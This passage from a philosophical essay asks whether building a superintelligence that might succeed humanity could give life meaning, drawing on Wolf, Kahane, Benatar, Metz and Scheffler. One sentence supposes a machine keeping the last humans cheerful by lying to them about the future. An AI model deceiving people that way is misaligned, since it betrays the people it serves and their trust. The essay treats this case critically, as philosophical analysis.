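Every figure in the bottom row is zero, so the possibility that nothing matters gives no reason for or against building a superintelligence. The decision depends entirely on the top row. If the only risk is a worthless successor, building a superintelligence is the better bet as long as the chance of a good successor is above 5%, since 5% of 1,000 is 50. This low threshold explains some of the wager's appeal. But if a bad successor would create great misery, the chance of a good one has to be above 52.5%.

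The wager also doesn't favour building one *now*. If failure would mean misery, a 60% chance of success has an expected value of 200. If fifty more years of work would raise the chance to 90%, the expected value would be 800. Anyone who accepted these figures should wait, unless the delay itself caused an extremely large loss.

The kind of successor humans build could also affect how meaningful the builders' own lives are. Some philosophers think that a life can contain "anti-meaning", which reduces its meaning, and that cruelty and senseless destruction are likely sources of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar objection to the idea that God would make life much more meaningful. If pleasing God would add a great deal of meaning, displeasing him would presumably take away as much. By the same reasoning, making a monstrous successor could be the worst thing humans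 ever did if making a wonderful one would be the greatest.

Even if a greater mind found real goodness, it might not act on it. Davis also leaves out Korsgaard's view that everything good must be good *for* someone. If Korsgaard is right, a machine could search the cosmos for a meaning, find none, and still destroy much that mattered.

In 1996, aged 17, Eliezer Yudkowsky defended something close to Davis's wager. Davis quotes an essay in which he called building superintelligence the "Interim Meaning of Life" and asked how we can justify staying in the rat race "if we don't know why we're running". He argued that a superintelligence would have a better chance than people of finding out what is right and doing it. He later changed his mind and became one of the best-known critics of building superintelligence. Davis thinks he lost his faith in meaning, but someone can believe that kindness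 is really good and still doubt that every intelligent mind would care about it.

Nagel gives a good reason to think that nobody needs an interim meaning. Taking an aspirin for a headache or pulling a child's hand away from a hot stove makes sense without a greater mind to explain it. If every reason needed a further reason, a superintelligence's reasons would need one too. Nagel also thinks that any larger purpose is open to the same doubts as an individual life, so a person who can question the point of her career can also question the point of a galaxy full of machines.

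Davis allows that the answer might be far beyond us. She compares humans to the ants that builders killed while constructing New York, which will never understand the project they died for. The comparison hurts her case, because nobody thinks that building New York gave those ants' lives meaning. It closely resembles Nagel's food case, in which creatures also die for an enterprise whose significance they can't grasp.

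Davis could reply that people often trust what they don't understand. Metz says that purpose theory can hold even if we don't know God's purpose, just as utilitarianism can hold even if we don't know which acts will have the best results. But a utilitarian knows what she is aiming at. Believers who don't know God's plan trust him because they think he is good, and a child takes bitter medicine from her mother because she knows her mother. Nobody knows a machine that doesn't exist yet in that way.

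Davis's second and third demands therefore conflict. She appeals to a meaning that may be too great for people to comprehend to show that the successor's purposes would be good. But she also says that a meaning of life has to be intuitive enough to comfort an ordinary person on a bad day. She seems to see the difficulty, because she ends by saying that if there is an ultimate meaning of life, it may not be "the meaning of us".

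### Who would share in the meaning?

Even if the successor were good, most people would have had nothing to do with building it. The philosopher Susan Wolf's influential theory of what makes an individual's life meaningful helps to show who could share in the achievement. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2010) holds that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", that is, when a person loves something worth loving, and she can actively engage with it. A man who devotes himself to collecting an enormous ball of string may love what he does, but Wolf doesn't think it is worthwhile enough to make his life meaningful.

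An engineer who loves working on AI and helps make a machine that turns out to be good meets all three requirements. A colleague who does the same work only for the salary lacks the love, and an enthusiast who reads about AI every night but has no part in it lacks the engagement. If the machine turns out to be terrible, perhaps after her death, even the devoted engineer loses the meaning she thought she had, because her project was never worth loving.

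One man's old forum posts about lawnmower repair helped to train the model. He liked mowers and enjoyed helping strangers, so on Wolf's account the posts may have added a little meaning to his life when he wrote them, but his unwitting contribution to a superintelligence adds nothing more. Hauskeller (2016) explains in *Susan Wolf on Meaning in Life* that the fulfilment Wolf has in mind comes from active engagement with what we love. *Fitting Fulfilment* (2018) finds a further requirement in her work, that the person must be able to recognise the thing as a source of fulfilment. The man has never heard that his posts were used this way, so he can't recognise that use as a source of fulfilment.

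So the people who could share in this meaning are mainly those who build the machine and those who knowingly support them, such as electricians who care what their data centre is for. A nurse or a gardener would have to find meaning elsewhere. On Wolf's theory, they can find it in their own work, because they can love it and it is worth doing whatever happens to AI.

Davis might answer that she is asking what the human species means, not what any one life means, and Maden (2025) notes that Wolf isn't much interested in ultimate meaning. A species might have a meaning that few of its members share, as a football club can win the league when most of its supporters have never played for it. But the supporters are happy because they chose the club. Someone who never wanted a superintelligence, and may lose her place in the world because of it, has less reason to be happy.

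Other theories would include more people. Subjectivists think that caring about something is enough to give a life meaning, so the enthusiast's life would gain meaning from AI even though she has no part in it. But it would gain as much from a ball of string if she cared about that instead, so this theory gives no reason to single out superintelligence as the meaning of life. Some consequentialists think a life gets its meaning from the good it does, whether or not the person cares about that good. The man with the lawnmowers would then get a tiny amount of credit for a good successor and some blame for a bad one.

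A few philosophers have recently argued that being loved can also add meaning to a person's life, even if the person did nothing to earn it. If they are right, a superintelligence could give people's lives some meaning by loving them, even if they had never heard of it. It would have to care about them for their own sake, including those who had been no use to it.

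## Does meaning depend on human importance or a human future?

Even a superintelligence that loved people would change their place in the world. They would no longer be the most intelligent beings they knew of, and if it gradually replaced them over the generations, there would eventually be no more humans. Some people think meaning depends on humanity being important, so they would expect to lose it if a superintelligence surpassed us. Others think it depends on humanity having a future, because much of what we do now is for people who will live later.

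### Size and duration

In the essay that imagines humans as food, Nagel argues that life can't be absurd because we are tiny or soon die, though people commonly feel that these facts make it pointless. If a life of seventy years is absurd, it would be infinitely absurd if it lasted forever. If we are absurd at our present size, we would be no less absurd if we filled the universe. Nagel also answers the complaint that nothing we do now will matter in a million years. If that is so, then by the same reasoning nothing that is true in a million years matters now, including the fact that our acts won't matter then.

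This counts against one of the attractions of successionism, that machines could last for billions of years and spread across the galaxy. If a friendship or a discovery is pointless on one planet in one century, repeating it on a million planets won't change that.

### Kahane on being alone

Nagel admitted that people who think about how small they are often feel that life is meaningless, but said the connection was unclear. The philosopher Guy Kahane (2013) suggests one in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*. Danaher (2013) points out in *Are we cosmically insignificant?* that Kahane doesn't challenge Nagel's view that size has little to do with value. Kahane thinks that people who feel insignificant are worrying about something other than size.

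Kahane calls this significance, which is roughly how much attention a thing deserves, given everything else of value in view. If you have just seen a terrible accident, the stain on your suit doesn't deserve a thought, although it is as bad as it would be on any other day. A tragedy that fills several pages of the *Didcot Gazette* may get a footnote in a history of Oxfordshire and no mention in a history of England. A thing can therefore become less significant as the view widens, even though its value stays the same.

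Kahane thinks people overlook how empty the universe is when they naturally conclude that its size shrinks human significance to almost nothing. A person in agony among many other sufferers has to share our concern with them, but if she is the only sufferer in a vast hall, the size of the hall makes no difference. For all we know, the universe is like that hall. If there are no minds anywhere else, humans and the Earth's other sentient animals may be the only things in it that matter for their own sake, and what happens here decides whether the universe as a whole is good or bad.

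Williams would say there is no cosmic point of view from which anyone could be important or unimportant. Kahane replies that this confuses where value comes from with how much of the universe we consider. Even if all value comes from human concerns, we can still ask how much value the universe contains and where it is, just as someone who thinks people invented mathematics can still calculate the age of the universe.

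Kahane's reasoning about aliens and God also applies to a machine. Suppose, with invented figures again, that human life is worth 50 units for its own sake and a conscious superintelligence is worth 1,000, and ignore the animals for simplicity. Before the machine exists, humans account for all the value. Afterwards they account for 50 units out of 1,050, which is less than 5%. Humans have become much less significant, but human life is still worth 50 units.

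Humans would also lose any value they had from being rare. Kahane thinks that being the only intelligent life in an enormous, empty universe would make them more precious, and an intelligent machine would mean they were no longer the only one. Their joy would still be just as good, and their pain just as bad. If the machine felt nothing, though, humans would presumably keep the value they had from being rare.

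Kahane also says a thing can be significant because of the value it brings about, so the bootloader story would raise human significance in one way and lower it in another. The people who made a machine worth 1,000 would have done the most important thing in human history, but a woman born a century later would belong to a species that accounts for less than 5% of what matters.

This probably wouldn't take much meaning from her life. Kahane observes that individuals are already insignificant because there are billions of other people, and, adapting Sartre, writes that "insignificance is other people". A teacher is now one eight-billionth of humanity, and with the machine added she would account for one 168-billionth of what matters. If having such a small share hasn't spoiled her forty years of teaching, having an even smaller one probably won't either.

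The fall in significance could matter more to what others think they should do about us. Kahane says that if the universe contains many other civilizations, whether humans went on existing would make little difference from the cosmic standpoint. He also says that what matters from that standpoint is that beings *like* us exist, and that they needn't be human. He calls humans hard to replace only if life is rare, and people who built millions of conscious machines would remove that condition themselves. So his essay is a good answer to anyone who feels insignificant in a vast universe, but it gives very little help against a successionist. To answer a successionist, people need the reasons he sets aside, such as their concern for themselves and for one another.

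Losing this importance would even bring some relief. Kahane thinks being alone in the universe would be a burden, because our extinction might end all value in it. If other minds could carry on, human extinction would still be terrible for humans, but less would depend on our avoiding mistakes.

### Benatar's regret

The philosopher David Benatar says in an interview on OUPblog that life has no cosmic meaning, because "There is no broader purpose that we serve." He thinks people therefore lack something important and are right to mind. He grants that they can find "terrestrial" meaning by making a difference to other people, and that this makes life go much less badly.

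Benatar says cosmic meaning would be good for much the same reasons as other kinds of meaning. People want to matter, and since life is full of struggle and ends in death, they reasonably want it to have a point. Benatar says that if humans had never existed, it would have made "absolutely no difference to the rest of the universe", and he thinks this warrants regret.

A believer in the bootloader view could offer him what he says is missing. If humans launched a machine that went on to rebuild a thousand solar systems, they would have served a broader purpose, or at least made a difference to the rest of the universe.

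It is hard to know how much this offer is worth. *Benatar and Metz on Cosmic Meaning and Anti-natalism*, an article on the dispute, describes the missing good as an impact on the entire universe, for ever. A superintelligence would fail that standard too, because it couldn't travel faster than light, most galaxies are already moving out of reach, and the stars will eventually burn out. If we ask only for a very large impact, Kahane has a good objection: a supernova has an enormous impact but is of no significance if it makes no difference to anything of value. He would also say that Benatar is looking at the wrong kind of difference, because if we are alone, the distant galaxies would be the same without us but nothing anywhere would have mattered.

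Other critics think Benatar uses the wrong standard. *Why the indifference of the universe is irrelevant to life's meaning* holds that people get meaning by engaging with things that are good in themselves, which they can do even if the universe is indifferent. Trisel (2019), in *How Human Life Matters in the Universe*, replies on Benatar's own terms. He argues that humans have already gone beyond their limits in ways that count from the cosmic perspective, and that they could give human life more meaning through fundamental achievements such as working out how life began. This answer is riskier once machines do science, because a machine may well make such discoveries before we do.

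Metz, who defended the idea of a purpose that God requests, replies that we shouldn't much regret lacking a good we could never have had. He holds that regret is more reasonable the closer we came to having the good. A runner has good reason to be upset if she misses the Olympic team by a hundredth of a second, but not if she can't outrun a train.

Superintelligence might weaken Metz's reply. Nobody can cross the galaxy now, so nobody has much reason to be disappointed about not doing it. But suppose that by 2150 a few rich people have turned themselves into vastly greater minds and left for the stars. A woman who couldn't afford to join them would have come much closer to that kind of life than anyone alive now, so by Metz's principle she could reasonably be more disappointed. She would still be wrong to conclude that her life on Earth had no meaning, because she could find meaning in other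 things, such as a good marriage.

### Was the centre ever a place of honour?

People have lost a special place before, and we might learn from what happened. Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, described three blows that science had dealt to human self-esteem. Copernicus had shown that the Earth wasn't the centre of the universe, Darwin had shown that humans descended from animals, and Freud believed he himself had shown that we aren't masters of our own minds. The philosopher Nietzsche also thought that man had been rolling downhill since Copernicus. One could easily add artificial intelligence as a fourth blow and predict that people will lose a little more meaning.

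But it isn't clear that Copernicus took away anything worth having. Kahane points out that the traditional view put hell at the centre of the Earth, so in Dante's *Inferno* Satan is at the centre of the universe. Believers didn't think that God lived there either, yet they still thought he was important. Kahane also cites Dennis Danielson's article about the usual story, "The Great Copernican Cliché".

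The new astronomy frightened some people. Pascal wrote that the silence of its infinite spaces terrified him, and the young Bertrand Russell thought that without God people must build their lives on "unyielding despair". Russell later wrote that there was "no reason to worship mere size", since Newton was much smaller than a hippopotamus, and he kept campaigning for causes into his nineties. One philosopher's recovery is weak evidence, but nearly everyone now learns about the solar system as a child, and few despair over it.

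This is only mildly reassuring about AI, because the cases are different. Copernicus moved the Earth from the centre without putting anyone else there. Darwin gave humans humbler ancestors but left them the cleverest animals on the planet. Neither suggested that humans exist for the sake of something else. On Kahane's account, a greater mind would change human significance, which Copernicus did not.

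Religion provides a closer comparison. Kahane says that if God exists, humans are of "absurdly negligible" value next to him, angels probably outrank them, and even Satan is far more significant than humans. Hundreds of millions of people have believed something like this and found their lives full of meaning, so people can live happily believing that a much greater mind exists. However, most of them also believed that this mind loved them, and their sense of meaning may have depended on that belief.

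### The world after your death

Suppose you know that you will live a life of normal length, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, uses this case to ask how much our lives depend on other people living after us. By the "afterlife" he means those people's lives, since he doesn't believe that we live on after our own deaths.

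He thinks we would be appalled. In his view, hardly anyone would say that it doesn't matter because they won't be there, and few of us would weigh the joy the asteroid would end against the suffering to see whether it was good news on balance. He takes this as a sign that we want the particular things we value to last, and not only the best consequences, whatever they are.

Many activities would then seem less worthwhile. Scheffler's main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, and its value lies in the patients it would save over many years, so a researcher who knew about the asteroid might well lose heart. Yet researchers willingly work on cures they don't expect to live to see, so their own deaths don't make the work seem pointless in the way that everyone else's would. In this respect, Scheffler says, the survival of others matters more to us than our own.

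The asteroid also kills everyone we love, which could explain our horror by itself. To remove this complication, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody dies early, but people know they are the last generation. They sink into apathy. They even lose interest in sex, and the British government opens national porn shops to revive it in case fertility returns. The narrator finds that his pleasure in books, music and wine comes rarely and feels much like pain.

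Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail, but his *afterlife conjecture* is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to do them and stop caring about them. If that is right, people are less selfish than they seem. World leaders don't treat the fact that everyone alive today will be dead before very long as a crisis, but they would treat an end to births as one, for the sake of people nobody has met.

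One selfish explanation is that the last generation would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler grants that this would be part of the horror. But he asks us to suppose that "thoughtfully preprogrammed caregiver robots" kept everyone comfortable to the end, and he does not believe people would then be calm about being the last generation.

Shiller's plan for a gradual, voluntary extinction closely resembles this scenario, except that his machines would be conscious heirs as well as company for the last humans. So it matters a great deal to his plan whether such heirs could do for us what human descendants do.

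### Would machines do as heirs?

The answer depends on what each activity needs from the future. The examples below are mostly Scheffler's, and the last column extends them to machines.

| Activity | What it needs from the future | Could machine heirs supply it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Looking for a cure for cancer | Patients | No |
| Making buildings safer in earthquakes | Someone who uses buildings | Partly |
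| Writing a novel | Readers | Perhaps, if they could enjoy it |
| Keeping up a tradition | People who share its values | Only if they took it up |
| Helping a nation to flourish | The nation | Probably not |
| Relieving severe pain | Nothing | No need |
| Friendship | Probably not much | No need |

In a long footnote, Scheffler considers heirs who aren't human. Suppose we knew that humans were about to disappear but that a new species of persons would suddenly appear on Earth. If this restored our confidence, then we care about the survival of persons in general. If it didn't, perhaps we care about humans in particular. Or perhaps we care about whoever will share our values and carry on our traditions, in which case humans without our values would not restore our confidence.

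He himself thinks most of us hope later generations will share our values, but also want humans to survive even though we know their values will change in ways we wouldn't always welcome. The new species might give us "some consolation", depending on what it was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem just as good.

His reason is that we want what he calls a personalized relation to the future. Someone who dies among friends, or as a member of a community that will go on, can imagine the world after her death as a party she had to leave early. Without those connections, that world seems more like a gathering of strangers. He doubts that we would feel such a connection to the new species.

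Artificial minds might do better than Scheffler's new species, because people would have made and taught them, and might have lived beside them for years. A widower who had talked to the same machine every evening for two decades could reasonably expect it to remember him. Scheffler stresses how much we want to be remembered, since many people feel that they will be truly gone only when everyone has forgotten them. But he also notes that most of us care about groups whose members we have never met. If a fisherman in Norway hopes that there will always be Norwegian fishermen, a machine that remembers him wouldn't fulfill that hope.

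Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, reads Scheffler as saying that our lives get much of their meaning from contributing to the good of later people. Metz instead thinks the end of humanity would be so bad for us because of our attachment to humanity. If contribution is what matters, machines could take the place of later people wherever they could benefit from our work, but if attachment is what matters, they couldn't, because being useful to something else doesn't replace what we are attached to. For example, a man who loved his old school wouldn't be consoled after it closed to hear that a better school was using its textbooks.

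Some people will probably become attached to machines too. That would give them another reason to be glad that the machines would go on, but they would still have the same reason to be sorry that humans wouldn't.

### Wolf and the last generation

Susan Wolf, whose theory of meaning requires people to love something worth loving, wrote a reply to Scheffler that appears alongside his lectures. According to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she agrees that news of humanity's coming extinction would shake us badly at first, but sees no good reason for us not to "snap out of it" eventually. In her view, the last generation would still have time to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

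Scheffler and Wolf both discuss Alvy Singer, the boy in Woody Allen's film *Annie Hall* who won't do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. Both agree that Alvy should do his homework, since the end is billions of years away. Scheffler thinks Alvy would have a point if the end were only eighty years away. Wolf thinks he should do his homework even then.

It is puzzling that the date should matter so much. We know that humanity will end some day, and that doesn't trouble most of us, so why would it be devastating to learn that the day is close? A simple model can help. Suppose that the worth of each generation's activities has two parts. They are worth 6 units whatever happens later, and they get a bonus of 0.4 times the worth of what the next generation does:

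V(now) = 6 + 0.4 × V(next)

If the generations went on forever, each would be worth 10, because 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10. The last generation gets no bonus, so it is worth only 6. The generation before it is worth 6 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, the one before that is worth 9.36, and a few generations earlier the loss is too small to notice. This explains how an end just after Alvy's death could take away much of the point of what he does, while an end in billions of years takes away practically nothing.

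The figures are invented, but the model also shows why an activity's worth can't all come from the bonus. If it did, the last generation's activities would be worth 0, the previous generation's would be worth 0.4 × 0 = 0, and so on back to ours. Since humanity will certainly end, nothing anyone does now would be worth anything. Scheffler doesn't claim this. He thinks relief from severe pain would matter just as much in an infertile world, and friendship would keep a good deal of its importance. So he and Wolf disagree about how much worth is independent of the bonus. Wolf seems right that it includes more than Scheffler suggests, since a string quartet playing to the last audience on Earth would still be making beautiful music.

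The last human generation would have 6 units if nobody followed it and 10 if humans did, so machine heirs would have to make up only the 4-unit difference. If they made up half of it, the last generation would have 8 units. This matches Scheffler's guess that machine heirs would be some consolation but not as good as human ones. Even if their heirs meant nothing to them, the last humans would still have 6 units and could live meaningful lives.

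Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher who replied to Scheffler, suspects that our wish for humanity to continue is little more than a product of natural selection. That may be its origin, but Scheffler had already given a fair reply to this sort of point in his lectures, where he says that an evolutionary explanation of parental love doesn't show that it isn't really love.

The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews thinks that Scheffler and his critics were wrong to take their examples from recent films and novels and leave out religion. The Psalms say that the heavens and the earth will "wear out like a garment", and many biblical writers thought that the end might come at any time. They took this as a reason to care more about how they lived and to help people in distress. This is a good but imperfect counterexample to the idea that people who expect the end will sink into apathy,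 because many of the early Christians who expected the end also expected to be raised from the dead, while the people in James's novel had much less to look forward to.

### What feelings can show

So far the evidence about how people would feel consists of a novel, some thought experiments and a few historical examples. Scheffler admits that such guesses are of "questionable reliability" and impossible to verify, and that James's speculations have no special authority. Good surveys could tell us more about how people feel about being surpassed, though it would be hard to ask them about something none of them has lived through.

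Even if psychologists found that most people would feel their lives had lost their meaning, that would not settle whether their lives had in fact lost it. Scheffler separates three claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that we would stop caring about many things if we stopped believing that people would live after us. The second is that those things would be less valuable if nobody lived after us. The third is that we are justified in caring about them only if somebody will. His conjecture directly supports only the first. It shows at most that we tacitly believe the other two, and he accepts that we might be mistaken.

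He illustrates the difference with a pill. Suppose no more children will be born, and someone offers you a pill that makes you believe they will. If you took it, you would feel as enthusiastic about your work as ever. But if you think the work has lost its point, you won't think the pill would restore it, because you want there to actually be children. The same would be true of a machine that kept the last humans cheerful by lying to them about the future.

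People can also feel meaning that isn't there. In the OUPblog interview, Benatar gives the example of a man who finds it meaningful to pray to a god who doesn't exist. The man may get comfort from praying, but if the point was to speak to the god, he hasn't done so. Meaning can also exist without being felt. A nurse with severe depression may be sure that her work is worthless on the day she saves a child's life, and the child's parents would be right to disagree.

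If people felt that their lives had become pointless because a greater mind existed, the feeling wouldn't prove it. It might only show that they had always assumed they had to be the most important beings for their lives to have a point. In that case, someone might be able to talk them out of the feeling, as Wolf hopes to do with the last generation. But this wouldn't help much if the machine really was about to end the things they had spent their lives on.

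The feelings would still matter a great deal even if they were mistaken. People who lose heart stop looking after themselves and one another, and James's apathetic Britain would be a miserable place to live whether or not its inhabitants had reasoned well. If people went through a handover to machines happily, that would be good for them, but it wouldn't show that nothing of value had been lost, because they might not have noticed the loss.
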